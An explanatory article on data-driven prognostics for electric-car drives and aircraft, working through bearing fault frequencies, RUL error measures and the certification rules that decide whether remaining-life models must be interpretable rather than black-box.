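# Interpretable condition indicators and black-box models in the certification of data-driven prognostics

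## Prognostics, condition indicators and black-box models

Prognostics means estimating from measurements how far a part has worn and when it will fail. Its main output is the remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of cycles left before the part reaches its defined end of life. A mechanic makes this kind of estimate by listening to a wheel bearing and judging that it will last another thousand kilometres. A data-driven system makes it from sensor data, using a model fitted to the histories of earlier parts.

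Engineers can build a prognostic model on quantities with a known physical meaning, or they can train a neural network on raw sensor data to find whatever predicts failure. A large network of this kind is a black-box model because a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In an interpretable model, a person can directly read and check the inputs, intermediate quantities and rules.

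The difference matters most in certification, the finding by an authority or independent assessor that a product meets stated requirements. Some researchers assume that certification requires transparency. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa, 2025) says of electric drives that "certification requires that system behavior be understandable and trustworthy", but cites no rule for this. Whether any rule demands an interpretable model is a separate question from what transparency can guarantee and how much it reduces accuracy.

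### What wears out in an electric car's drive

An electric car's drive has several parts that wear in different ways. The battery supplies direct current, the inverter converts it to alternating current, the motor uses that to turn a shaft supported by bearings, and gears pass the torque to the wheels.

In the battery, the dominant ageing process is the growth of the solid-electrolyte interphase, a film on the graphite electrode. Electrons leak through the film and react on its far side, which makes more film and uses up capacity. A thicker film slows the leak, so the capacity lost so far, $Q$, grows at a rate proportional to $1/Q$ and therefore rises with the square root of time. A cell that lost 2% in its first year would lose about 4% in four years. *Consistent Modeling of SEI Growth via Electron Diffusion* (Köbbing, Black and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model of this kind to lithium iron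 phosphate cells and reproduced the fade at 40 to 70 °C with one set of parameters, though the model overestimated the loss during storage at high charge.

The inverter's chips warm up and cool down with every load cycle, and the stress cracks the solder under them or lifts off the wires bonded to their tops. The inverter's fast switching also harms the motor. Steep voltage rises set off partial discharges, small sparks in voids inside the winding insulation, which speed up the insulation's ageing, according to *Assessment of a 40-year-old induction motor*. Montanari, Myneni and colleagues (2025), in *Sensing and Analyzing Partial Discharge Phenomenology in Electrical Asset Components*, count such discharges among the most harmful processes for electrical insulation. *Research and Prospects of Digital Twin-Based Fault Diagnosis of Electric Machines* attributes about 32% of induction-motor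 damage to short circuits after insulation failure, but this figure may not apply to the permanent-magnet motors in many cars.

Electric current also damages bearings. The inverter induces a voltage on the motor shaft, and when this exceeds what the lubricant film can withstand, current sparks through the film and pits the steel. Repeated sparks can leave fluting, which *Effect of hBN Particle Size and Content on the Tribological Properties* describes as shallow, washboard-like grooves on the raceway, the track on which the balls run. *Review on Tribological and Vibration Aspects in Mechanical Bearings of Electric Vehicles* (2025) attributes about 40% of motor failures to bearings.

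Gear teeth bend each time they mesh, and a crack can start at the root. A University of Connecticut dataset described in *Deep Learning Algorithms for Rotating Machinery Intelligent Diagnosis* (2020) includes root cracks, flaked surfaces, chipped tips and missing teeth. *Feature Engineering and Artificial Intelligence Supported Approaches* describes faults in other components, such as magnets that lose their magnetisation in the heat and inverter capacitors that age.

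### From sensor signal to remaining useful life

No sensor measures wear directly, so engineers estimate it in steps. They first compute condition indicators from the raw signal. Each indicator is a number that changes as one kind of damage grows. They often merge several of these into a health indicator, a single number for overall wear. They then estimate the remaining useful life (RUL) from how the health indicator has changed over time. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026), a review of 212 studies, divides the work into detecting a fault, diagnosing its cause, assessing present health and predicting future health.

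*Failure-Mechanism Transferability of Cumulative-Damage Features for Health State Estimation* (Scarpa, Kusmenko and colleagues, 2026) studies power modules for automotive inverters. The condition indicator is the on-state voltage, the voltage drop across a chip while it conducts, which rises gradually as the module degrades. An industry guideline sets the end of life at a 5% rise over the new module's value. The paper's health indicator is $y = n/N$, where $n$ is the number of load cycles so far and $N$ is the number at which the module reaches the 5% rise, so $y$ runs from 0 to 1.

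For a module still at work nobody knows $N$, and the model has to estimate $y$ from the signals. The RUL then follows as

$$\text{RUL} = N - n = n\,\frac{1-y}{y}.$$

Suppose a module has done 40,000 cycles and the model returns $y = 0.80$, which implies that 10,000 cycles remain. If the model had returned 0.75, the estimate would be 13,333. An error of 0.05 in the health indicator can therefore increase the estimated remaining life by a third. Both estimates assume that future cycles will be as harsh as past ones.

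Wear is irreversible, so a good indicator should move in only one direction as wear accumulates. Its monotonicity is the degree to which it does so. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to impose this property on a model during training. Real signals, however, are not always monotonic. In the modules that Scarpa and colleagues tested, solder fatigue raised the voltage smoothly, while wire lift-off produced sudden steps and non-monotonic fluctuations.

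Condition indicators are one type of domain-informed feature, a model input designed from engineering knowledge of how the part works or fails. Another is the accumulated thermal stress on a module, which measures the module's past exposure and only indirectly its current condition.

### A worked indicator: the fault frequencies of a bearing

The geometry of a ball bearing predicts where in the vibration spectrum a given fault will show up. For example, the LDK UER204 bearing, used in the public XJTU-SY dataset from Xi'an Jiaotong University, has balls with a diameter $d$ of 7.92 mm. Its pitch circle, which passes through the centres of the balls, has a diameter $D$ of 34.55 mm. The contact angle $\phi$, the angle between the load on the balls and the radial plane, is zero. *RULSurv* (Lillelund, Pannullo and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of balls $n_b$ as eight. In the dataset's most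 heavily loaded test, the shaft turns 2,100 times a minute, so its rotation frequency $f_r$ is 35 turns per second.

The outer ring stands still and the inner ring turns with the shaft. If a ball rolls between them without slipping, its centre moves at half the speed of the inner surface, so the cage, which spaces the balls, turns at $\frac{35}{2}(1 - 7.92/34.55)$, or 13.49 turns per second. Eight balls pass a pit in the outer race on each turn of the cage, so they strike it $8 \times 13.49$, or about 108, times per second. A pit in the inner race turns with the shaft, which is $35 - 13.49 = 21.51$ turns per second faster than the cage, so balls strike it about 172 times per second. The two rates add up to $8 \times 35 = 280$, as they should.

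| Damaged part | Frequency | Formula | At 35 turns per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer race | Ball pass frequency, outer race | $\frac{n_b f_r}{2}\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)$ | 107.9 Hz |
| Inner race | Ball pass frequency, inner race | $\frac{n_b f_r}{2}\left(1+\frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)$ | 172.1 Hz |
| Ball | Ball spin frequency | $\frac{D f_r}{2d}\left[1-\left(\frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)^2\right]$ | 72.3 Hz |
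| Cage | Fundamental train frequency | $\frac{f_r}{2}\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)$ | 13.5 Hz |

Each strike makes the metal ring at its natural frequencies, often above 10 kHz. Analysts filter the signal to isolate that ringing, trace how its amplitude rises and falls, and take the spectrum of this envelope. A peak near 108 Hz suggests a pit in the outer race, and one near 172 Hz a pit in the inner race. A technician can take the bearing apart to check.

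The indicator has limits. Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa note that healthy bearings also vibrate somewhat at these frequencies, so a reading needs a baseline. Their own indicators, spectral fault receptive fields, are filters around the same frequencies. Measured peaks also differ slightly from the calculated values. Just before failure, according to Lillelund and colleagues, the spectrum shifts towards random noise, which can hide a sharp peak. The frequencies also change with shaft speed, and at 40 turns per second the outer-race value is 123 Hz. The laboratory tests hold the speed constant, but the speed of a car on the road is rarely constant.

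### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers use "interpretable" loosely. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that the field has no agreed definitions and treats "interpretable" and "explainable" as interchangeable. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods, distinguishes several senses, including interpretability of the data, of the model, and of a trained model through an additional method. Four senses are worth distinguishing in prognostics.

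A model may have meaningful inputs. For example, the vibration strength at 108 Hz is meaningful because an engineer knows what it measures and what should make it rise.

Some models can be read directly, such as a decision tree with a few branches or the fault detector that Lillelund and colleagues built. The detector compares the vibration in each fault band with its level at the start of the bearing's life and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. It has no learned weights, and a person chooses its two main settings. A reader can also see a weakness in the threshold formula, which includes the bearing's end of life, a value nobody knows while the bearing is running. Lillelund and colleagues suggest using the rated life instead.

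Some models compute meaningful intermediate quantities before they reach an answer. For example, a model for motor windings could predict torque, derive the winding temperature from it, and then apply the Arrhenius formula, in which chemical ageing speeds up exponentially with temperature. Even if the part that predicts torque is opaque, an engineer can compare the derived temperature with a thermometer reading.

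A post-hoc explanation uses a second method to account for a black-box model's output after the model has produced it. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026), on Scania trucks, uses SHAP, which divides a single prediction into contributions from each input. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) lists the weaknesses of such techniques. Some assume that contributions add up, and some mislead when inputs are correlated, as sensor readings on one machine usually are.

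A model can be hard to interpret even when its inputs have clear meanings, as in the paper by Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa. They compute eight indicators, one for each of four fault types on each of two vibration sensors, and each has a clear mechanical meaning. The indicators go into a bagged regressor, which averages many models, each trained on a different random resample of the data. One version also includes the ten previous readings, for 88 inputs in all. An engineer can check any of these inputs against the geometry of the bearing, but following how the ensemble turns them into a remaining life is about as hard as in a small neural network.

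### Few failures to learn from

A model that predicts failure needs examples of failure, ideally run-to-failure records, each containing the full sensor history of one unit operated until it failed. Good maintenance prevents the failures that these records require. Lillelund and colleagues cite figures from the bearing maker SKF, according to which about 90% of industrial bearings outlive the machines they are installed in and only about 0.5% leave service because they failed.

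Laboratories overload parts to make them fail sooner. Even with overloading, the XJTU-SY team needed two years to run 15 bearings to failure, and *XJTU-SY Rolling Element Bearing Accelerated Life Test Datasets* calls such full-life data "extremely scarce", partly because of the cost. In the harshest test, the load was 12 kN on a bearing with a dynamic rating of 12.82 kN. Under that load, one bearing in ten should fail within 9.6 hours. Such severe overload can itself cause damage, for example through local flash heating, so the records may not match the slow wear of a bearing in a car.

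Most records from service fleets are censored, meaning that the part was removed or observation ended before the part failed, so we know only that it lasted at least that long. Survival models, which estimate the probability that a part lasts beyond a given time, can use these records as well as records of failures.

With so few units, the validity of a test depends on how researchers split them between training and testing. Two snapshots of one bearing taken a minute apart are nearly identical, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the model can score well by recognising the bearing. A fair test uses held-out units, which are physical units whose data were not used to train or tune the model. Researchers who want to know which component of a model accounts for its performance also run ablations, experiments that change one component and leave everything else the same.

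### Measuring the error

Two error measures dominate the literature. With $m$ estimates $\hat{y}_i$ and true values $y_i$, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean square error (RMSE) are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\hat{y}_i - y_i\right|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\hat{y}_i - y_i\right)^2}.$$

MAE and RMSE are both in the same unit as the quantity being estimated. If four estimates are off by 5, 5, 5 and 25 hours, the MAE is 10 hours and the RMSE is 13.2 hours, because squaring gives the largest error more weight. Lillelund and colleagues report that, with a quarter of the records censored and under the heaviest load, a linear survival model predicted the onset of damage with an MAE of 14.7 minutes, against 18.5 minutes for a linear model that cannot handle censoring.

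Neither measure distinguishes early predictions from late ones, although their consequences in service are very different. An early prediction wastes some usable life and requires a workshop visit, while a late one lets the part fail on the road or in the air. Scoring that penalizes a missed failure more than a needless check can push a model strongly toward early predictions. In the Scania study, which used such scoring, the model put 51 of the 60 test-set trucks closest to failure in the most urgent class, along with 2,928 of the 4,903 trucks in the healthiest class.

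### Who certifies what

"Certification" covers several decisions by different bodies, and only some of these are public authorities.

In component qualification, an industry practice, manufacturers put a type of part through standard stress tests. For inverter modules, these tests follow the guideline AQG 324, which also supplies the 5% limit above. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, electronic components currently last around 8,000 hours but need to last up to 120,000, or nearly 14 years of continuous operation. Open Access Government's *ARCHIMEDES Project ensures extended ECS lifetime* (2024) reports that it is difficult to prove such lifetimes with accelerated tests at the same cost and in the same time. The EU project it describes, which includes the work of Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa, is investigating RUL prediction as part of the solution.

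A functional-safety assessment evaluates whether a vehicle's electronics could cause unacceptable risk by malfunctioning. The assessor is independent of the developers but does not have to be a state body.

Type approval is the legal form of certification for road vehicles in Europe and many other countries. A national authority must find that a type of vehicle meets the regulations before the manufacturer may sell it.

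Authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency grant airworthiness approval for aircraft. They can also grant an operator a maintenance credit, which is permission to replace or change a scheduled inspection because a monitoring system covers the same failure. Inspectors then no longer check the part on the old schedule, so if the system predicts a failure too late, there is one fewer inspection that might catch it.

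## What the rules for road vehicles require

Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa object to black-box models that bypass what engineers already know, claiming that certification requires understandable behaviour. They grant that such models often perform well. They later add that the criteria for judging an indicator must be quantifiable and provide foundations for certification. They do cite a source for this second claim, a 2008 paper by Saxena and colleagues.

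The documents that govern road vehicles mostly require measured performance rather than a model that an assessor can understand, and they also require a good deal of documentation. An assessor can measure a model's error without understanding the model, and can fully understand a model that turns out to be inaccurate.

These documents also differ in how binding they are. EU regulations are law. ISO standards are voluntary, though carmakers write them into supplier contracts, and assessors treat them as the state of the art. ISO technical reports are informative and contain no requirements. Technical specifications and publicly available specifications do contain requirements, but ISO publishes them on subjects where it is not ready to issue a full standard.

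### Predicted wear in the hardware safety argument

ISO 26262 is the functional-safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Developers identify the hazards that a malfunction could cause and give each an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The level determines how rigorously they must specify, test and document the system. The standard also sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. ProteanTecs' *Predictive and Prescriptive Maintenance in the Context of Automotive Functional Safety* (2022) lists these targets. ProteanTecs sells chip-monitoring technology, so its arguments for prediction need some caution, but the targets come from the standard.

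| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Rate of dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10 FIT |

One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is

$$\text{SPFM} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\text{uncovered}}}{\lambda_{\text{total}}},$$

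where $\lambda_{\text{total}}$ is the failure rate of all the safety-related hardware and $\lambda_{\text{uncovered}}$ is the rate of failures that lead directly to a dangerous malfunction because no safety mechanism catches them. The latent fault metric deals with faults that are harmless alone and stay unnoticed until a second fault joins them.

A wear prediction counts as a safety mechanism in this calculation. For example, if an inverter's hardware has a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT and existing mechanisms miss 20 FIT, the SPFM is 98%, too low for ASIL D. If 15 of those 20 FIT come from a fault that develops slowly, and a monitoring system predicts 80% of these failures early enough for a workshop to replace the part, the missed rate falls by 12 FIT to 8 FIT and the SPFM rises to 99.2%. The gain depends on the 80%, which engineers call the diagnostic coverage, and the developer has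 to justify that figure to the assessor.

ISO 26262 does not explicitly discuss mechanisms of this kind. According to ISO's technical report *Road vehicles* (ISO/TR 9839, 2023), users of the standard have traditionally tried to avoid slow degradation and assumed that faults do not change over time. The report offers ways to include predictive maintenance in an ISO 26262 safety argument. A developer can count the prediction towards the two metrics, as above, or present it as a dedicated measure, which is ISO 26262's term for an extra precaution, such as a burn-in test, that supports a claimed failure rate. The report also covers the use of RUL predictions.

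Its central concept is the degrading fault, which worsens over time and can cause an error only after it passes a critical threshold. The monitoring system has to detect the fault, and someone has to react, before that point. For example, a crack in the solder might take ten months to become dangerous, and getting the car into a workshop might take three. A system that detects the crack within six months is then fast enough, but one that needs eight is too slow, however accurate it is by then.

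The report covers only electrical and electronic hardware, which includes an inverter module but not the bearings and gears. It also separates faults from normal degradation. A part that stops working after its expected lifespan has worn out and does not count as faulty, so much of what a RUL model predicts in an ordinary car is not a fault under the report's definition. The report still allows RUL estimates for both faults and normal degradation.

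The report is permissive about the choice of model. A note to its definition of predictive maintenance mentions machine learning, either in the vehicle or on a remote system, and the scope excludes specific technical implementations. Neither the definitions nor the scope requires an interpretable model. The developer needs evidence of coverage and timing.

Even that evidence can mislead if it ignores false alarms. ProteanTecs describes a hypothetical fleet of 5,000 devices, of which 58 fail within ten years. Its predictor catches half of the coming failures and wrongly flags 10% of healthy devices. Predictive maintenance keeps the fleet below 100 FIT for about eight years, up from almost seven. But by proteanTecs' own formula, the first round of predictions would flag $0.5 \times 58 + 0.1 \times 4{,}942 \approx 523$ devices, and only 29 of those would have failed. Workshops would therefore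 replace about 17 healthy devices for every one that would have failed.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

For guidance on machine learning, ISO/TR 9839 refers developers to another technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). That report covers all industries and sorts uses of AI along two axes.

The first axis is the usage level, which describes how close the AI comes to the safety function:

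| Level | Where developers use the AI | A possible case in prognostics |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A wear model that cuts the motor's power by itself |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A diagnostic model that reports a worn inverter module |
| B1 | Only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model that tunes the rule for cutting power |
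| B2 | Only during development, for a function that cannot | A model that helps to set a warning threshold |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A cloud service that gets weak modules replaced early, so that the shutdown function has less to do |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model that plans workshop staffing |

The cases in the last column are examples, and an assessor could rate some of them differently. ISO/IEC notes that the rating of a diagnostic function can change with its role, since the function may be critical to safety or one minor contributor among many.

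The second axis is the technology class. In Class I, developers can build and review the technology with existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify other methods, such as additional verification, that reduce the risk sufficiently. In Class III, they cannot identify such methods. A threshold on the vibration at 108 Hz would fall into Class I. A neural network that takes raw vibration as input would probably fall into Class II if its developers can test it well enough, and into Class III if they cannot. Readability helps developers show that a model is safe, but a model does not need to be readable to reach Class II.

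The introduction to TR 5469 comes closer to Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa's claim than anything else in these documents. It says that where scientists understand the relationship between the quantities that determine a function's behaviour, developers can build a transparent and sufficiently complete model and demonstrate that it is compatible with functional-safety requirements. Where no scientific model exists, the AI model may be neither transparent nor complete, and its compatibility is "hard to demonstrate". The extra effort gives a developer a good reason to choose fault frequencies over raw data, but the introduction does not make that choice compulsory.

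TR 5469 also records that some international standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions. Such a ban is a poor argument for interpretable models because it applies to all AI, including machine-learned decision trees that are easy to read.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, under the same title. They registered its first part, "Requirements", as a new project in May 2024. The third part, which will contain examples of application, was a committee draft when its voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The planned scope includes requirements and guidance on AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a design tool. Because TS 22440 will be a technical specification, developers will be able to claim conformity with it, which will give it more authority than TR 5469.

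Road vehicles already have a document of that intermediate rank, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 to AI in series-production vehicles and also covers AI outside the vehicle that can affect the vehicle's safety, which could include a prognostic service in the cloud. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI element, control data quality throughout the data's life cycle, analyse how the element can fail, and assemble the evidence in an assurance argument. They continue to monitor the element in the field. An explanation of the model's behaviour can be part of the evidence, but ISO/PAS 8800 does not restrict developers to interpretable models.

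ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems* (2025) is also a general standard for machine prognostics, though not an automotive one. It covers the data a prognosis needs and several types of modelling.

### Power modules: a physical limit without a model

The guideline AQG 324 comes from the European Center for Power Electronics (ECPE), an industry network, and binds suppliers through their customers' contracts.

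In power-cycling tests, engineers switch a load current on and off so that the chips heat up and cool down thousands of times. Short pulses of a few seconds mostly stress the bond wires and the solder near the chip, while longer ones also reach the solder further down. A module has reached the end of its life when its on-state voltage rises by 5% or its thermal resistance rises by 20%. The supplier builds a lifetime curve from the number of cycles to failure at different temperature swings.

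So AQG 324 does fix a physical condition indicator that is easy to understand. If a new module drops 1.60 V at the test current, it counts as worn out at 1.68 V. But the guideline has no rule on how a model in the car should predict when that happens. A developer could train a black-box network to forecast the number of cycles until the 5% rise, and engineers would check the forecast against the same voltage.

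The indicator is also harder to use on the road than in the laboratory. The on-state voltage changes with current and chip temperature, and a warmer chip can easily shift it by 80 mV. Test engineers control both the current and the temperature, but a monitoring system in a car has to estimate the temperature and correct for it, so an error in the correction can look like wear.

### The battery monitor: approval by measurement

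The battery is the part of the electric drive whose wear indicator is itself regulated. Global Technical Regulation No. 22 (GTR 22), which the United Nations adopted in 2022, requires manufacturers to equip each electric car and plug-in hybrid with a monitor of the state of certified energy (SOCE). SOCE is the battery's current usable energy as a percentage of its value at certification. A second monitor does the same for driving range. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, passenger cars must keep at least 80% of the certified energy for five years or 100,000 km and 70% for eight years or 160,000 km. Goods vehicles must keep at least 75% and 65% over the same periods.

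A global technical regulation binds manufacturers only after countries put it into their own law. The EU did this with *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, which raised the later minimum to 72% for cars and 67% for vans. The European Commission set the detailed rules in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1764* (2026). To get type approval, the manufacturer gives the authority a signed declaration that the vehicles meet the durability requirements, and may declare a higher percentage than the minimum. New types of car and van have had to comply since 29 November 2026, and all new cars and vans must comply from 29 November 2027, with later dates for small manufacturers.

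The manufacturer chooses the monitor's algorithm, which may be an equation for film growth or a neural network. Authorities then check the monitor's readings on cars in use.

In Part A of GTR 22, testers select between 3 and 16 properly maintained cars whose monitors belong to the same family. For each car they

1. read the SOCE from the monitor,
2. charge the battery fully and drive the car on a chassis dynamometer until the battery is empty, measuring the energy it delivers,
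3. divide that energy by the certified value to get the measured SOCE,
4. subtract the measured SOCE from the reading.

A battery certified at 60 kWh that now delivers 51 kWh has a measured SOCE of 85%. If the monitor shows 87%, the difference $x$ is 2 percentage points.

The tolerance is 5 points, applied to the average with an allowance for scatter. With $N$ cars, an average difference $\bar{x}$ and a standard deviation $s$, the family

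$$\text{passes if } \bar{x} \le 5 - a_N s, \qquad \text{fails if } \bar{x} > 5 + b_N s,$$

and otherwise the testers add another car. For three cars $a_3 = 2.124$ and $b_3 = 1.248$. Both factors shrink as the sample grows and reach zero at 16 cars, which forces a decision.

If three cars have differences of 1, 2 and 3 points, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. The limit for passing is then 2.88, and the family passes because its average is lower. If the differences are 3, 5 and 7 points, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. The limits are then 0.75 for passing and 7.50 for failing. The average lies between them, so the testers need a fourth car.

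A monitor that reads 10 points too low on every car passes Part A easily. But low readings would count against the manufacturer in Part B, where the authority collects readings remotely from at least 500 vehicles and at least 90% of those readings must be above the minimum. Part A therefore only has to catch monitors that overstate the battery's condition.

Some errors come from the driver's habits. If the owner only ever tops up the battery, the monitor gets little data on its capacity, and the reading may be out of date when the car is tested. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR 22* (2026) describes a working draft from July 2026 that would add a readiness status for the SOCE value and a counter for recent depth of discharge, and would require manufacturers to provide a procedure for updating the reading.

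This data-driven wear indicator has legal consequences, and the approval process tests its output but leaves the algorithm's internal workings to the manufacturer. It is the clearest counterexample to the claim that certification requires an understandable model.

It is less clear how far this carries over to other parts. Testers can find the true state of a battery in a day or so by emptying it, but they can't measure the wear of a bearing without taking the motor apart, and they can't check a prediction of remaining life until the part fails. The SOCE also describes only the present, and small errors in it grow when someone uses it for a forecast. Suppose a five-year-old battery has lost 22% of its energy and the monitor shows a loss of 18%. That error is within the tolerance, so the family could pass Part A with monitors like this one. If the loss grows with the square root of time, the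 battery will fall to 72% at 8.1 years old, but a forecast from the monitor's reading would give 12.1 years.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's 2024 AI Act comes closest to a legal demand for transparency. Providers of high-risk AI systems must make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that describe accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. The article does not require an interpretable model, so a neural network with good documentation and a meaningful output, such as an estimate of remaining life with an error range, might satisfy it.

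Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, an AI system counts as high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, and that product must need a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I lists vehicle type approval in Section B, and most of the Act, including Article 13, does not apply directly to Section B products.

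The Act applies to vehicles indirectly, by amending the vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, into account when it writes future technical rules on AI safety components. A transparency requirement for cars would come from those rules, and the Commission would have to decide what transparency means for a bearing monitor.

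*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the new Article 2(2), most of the Act still does not apply to Section B products. The exceptions are Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on real-world testing, Articles 102 to 112 and, where sectoral law has taken up the Act's requirements, the provisions on regulatory sandboxes. The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so makers of industrial machines are now treated similarly to carmakers. The rules for high-risk systems in products will apply from 2 August 2028.

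For prognostics, the narrower definition of a safety component may matter more. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of service efficiency, performance optimisation or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A model that predicts bearing wear so that a fleet operator can book workshop visits cheaply looks like service efficiency. If the operator relies on the model and stops inspecting the bearings, a late prediction could let a motor seize at speed, and the exception might apply. The same algorithm's legal status therefore depends on what people stop doing because they trust it, as with maintenance credits in aviation.

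### Why an assessor may still prefer physical indicators

None of these documents requires an interpretable model, yet an assessor who has to sign a safety case may well prefer one.

For traceability, developers following ISO 26262 link each safety requirement to the element that implements it and the test that verifies it. An engineer can trace the requirement "Raise a warning when the vibration at the outer-race frequency exceeds four times its starting level" to a few lines of code and test it with a synthetic signal. For a network trained on raw vibration, the developer can write requirements for the output and the training data, but no particular set of weights implements "detect a pit in the outer race".

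Physical indicators also make it easier for engineers to work out in advance what happens when each component of a system fails. If an accelerometer comes loose, the measured vibration falls in every fault band at once, and an engineer can predict that a threshold detector will miss a damaged bearing. The remedy is to check that the signal has not dropped below the normal level of a healthy machine. To learn how a neural network responds to a loose sensor, the developer has to test that case, and then the other ways a sensor can fail.

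Plausibility checks give only limited support for interpretable models, because checks on a model's output work just as well with a black box. A battery rarely regains much capacity, for example, and a damaged bearing does not repair itself, so an engineer can set limits on the output and reject readings that break them. The control measures in TR 5469 include a supervision function that keeps an AI system's behaviour within safe limits. A physical indicator also allows checks on intermediate quantities, such as the estimated chip temperature in an inverter, where an error may show up before it reaches the output.

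The operating range may be the strongest of the four reasons. The formula for a bearing's fault frequencies holds at any shaft speed, provided that the balls roll without slipping and the speed stays nearly constant during the measurement. An engineer can therefore state when the indicator is valid and switch it off otherwise. The valid range of a learned model depends on its training data, and ISO/IEC warns that a model will be wrong if the data leave out important cases. The developer of a black box can still define a range by testing it, but tests are finite, and a car meets combinations of speed, load and temperature that a laboratory test of 15 bearings does not cover.

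Interpretable inputs meet only some of these requirements. The bagged regressor that Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa use has such inputs, but its operating range depends on the bearings in its training data, as a neural network's would, and an assessor would have to test it in much the same way.

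## How aviation approves health monitoring

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to monitor the unbalance of engine rotors, which made vibration one of the first things monitored for aircraft maintenance, according to Ravi Rajamani's *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* (2025). Rajamani is a consultant who has long worked on the industry's standards for monitoring systems, so he has some stake in their success. By his account, most monitoring functions were added to aircraft because they saved money and had no effect on safety, so regulators had little to approve.

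That changes when an airline wants a maintenance credit. An authority then has to decide what evidence is enough to justify dropping or postponing an inspection.

### Earning a maintenance credit

Rajamani's example concerns the bearings of a jet engine. When a bearing starts to pit, metal particles break off into the oil. Magnetic chip detectors in the oil lines catch them, and every 100 flight hours a mechanic checks how much metal has stuck to the detectors. This scheduled task guards against bearing damage that grows until the bearing fails.

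The manufacturer then adds a sensor that continuously estimates how much debris the oil carries and raises an alert when the amount exceeds a threshold. This estimate is the condition indicator. With the sensor in place, the manufacturer proposes that mechanics check the chip detectors only every 500 hours, so the airline does one inspection instead of five. Whether this saves the airline money depends on the cost of an engine with the sensor.

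A sensor with less frequent inspections has to be as safe as the old inspection schedule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pitted bearing sheds debris for 300 hours before it becomes dangerous, and that a mechanic who checks the detectors during that time has a 70% chance of noticing the damage. On the old schedule, three inspections fall within the 300 hours, and the chance that all three miss the damage is $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$. On the new schedule, there is only a 60% chance that an inspection falls within the 300 hours, so inspections alone miss $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of damaged bearings. To bring this back to 2.7%, the sensor has to detect at least $1 - 0.027/0.58 = 95.3\%$ of damaged bearings, assuming that its misses are unrelated to the mechanic's.

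This calculation requires a detection rate and a warning time. It does not depend on whether a person can understand the sensor's software. A neural network that detected 97% of damaged bearings would qualify, while a simple threshold that detected 90% would not. But establishing the 97% rate requires data from many damaged bearings, and well-maintained engines produce few.

The manufacturer gets the onboard equipment approved as part of the aircraft's design, and the airline gets permission to use it in its maintenance programme. Checks continue after approval. Rajamani writes that the most direct check is to compare the system's output with what the workshop finds when it takes the part apart.

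### Helicopters

Helicopter operators use health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS), which mainly analyse vibration in the transmission. The FAA's guidance on approving them is Miscellaneous Guidance 15 (MG 15), a part of its advisory circular AC 29-2C that dates from around 2000.

*HUMS* (Lougee, 2002) summarises what an applicant must do under MG 15. The applicant assesses end-to-end criticality, from the sensor to the mechanic's action. The applicant also validates the credit, including the monitoring technique, the algorithm, its parameters and the limits at which a part must be removed, and defines what the operator does when the system raises an alert. Mitigating measures can lower the criticality. For the ordinary commercial computers that process the data on the ground, Rajamani lists measures such as dissimilar hardware, parallel data paths and independently developed software.

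MG 15 goes further than the battery rules for cars because the algorithm itself needs validation. That favours a method the applicant can explain, though an applicant could also validate an algorithm by running it on gearboxes with known damage.

This route has a poor record. A helicopter industry association said in a statement that no application for a maintenance credit had yet succeeded (HeliHub, 2010). In 2017 the authorities accepted an issue paper called "HUMS for credit". In May 2023 the helicopter manufacturers' representative told the international board of authorities that handles these papers that no HUMS had yet been certified for credit under that paper (IMRBPB, 2023). HUMS typically rely on vibration indicators that engineers derive from the geometry of gears and bearings, much like the fault frequencies of a ball bearing. Since these indicators are already interpretable, the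 lack of credits suggests that interpretability alone is not enough for approval.

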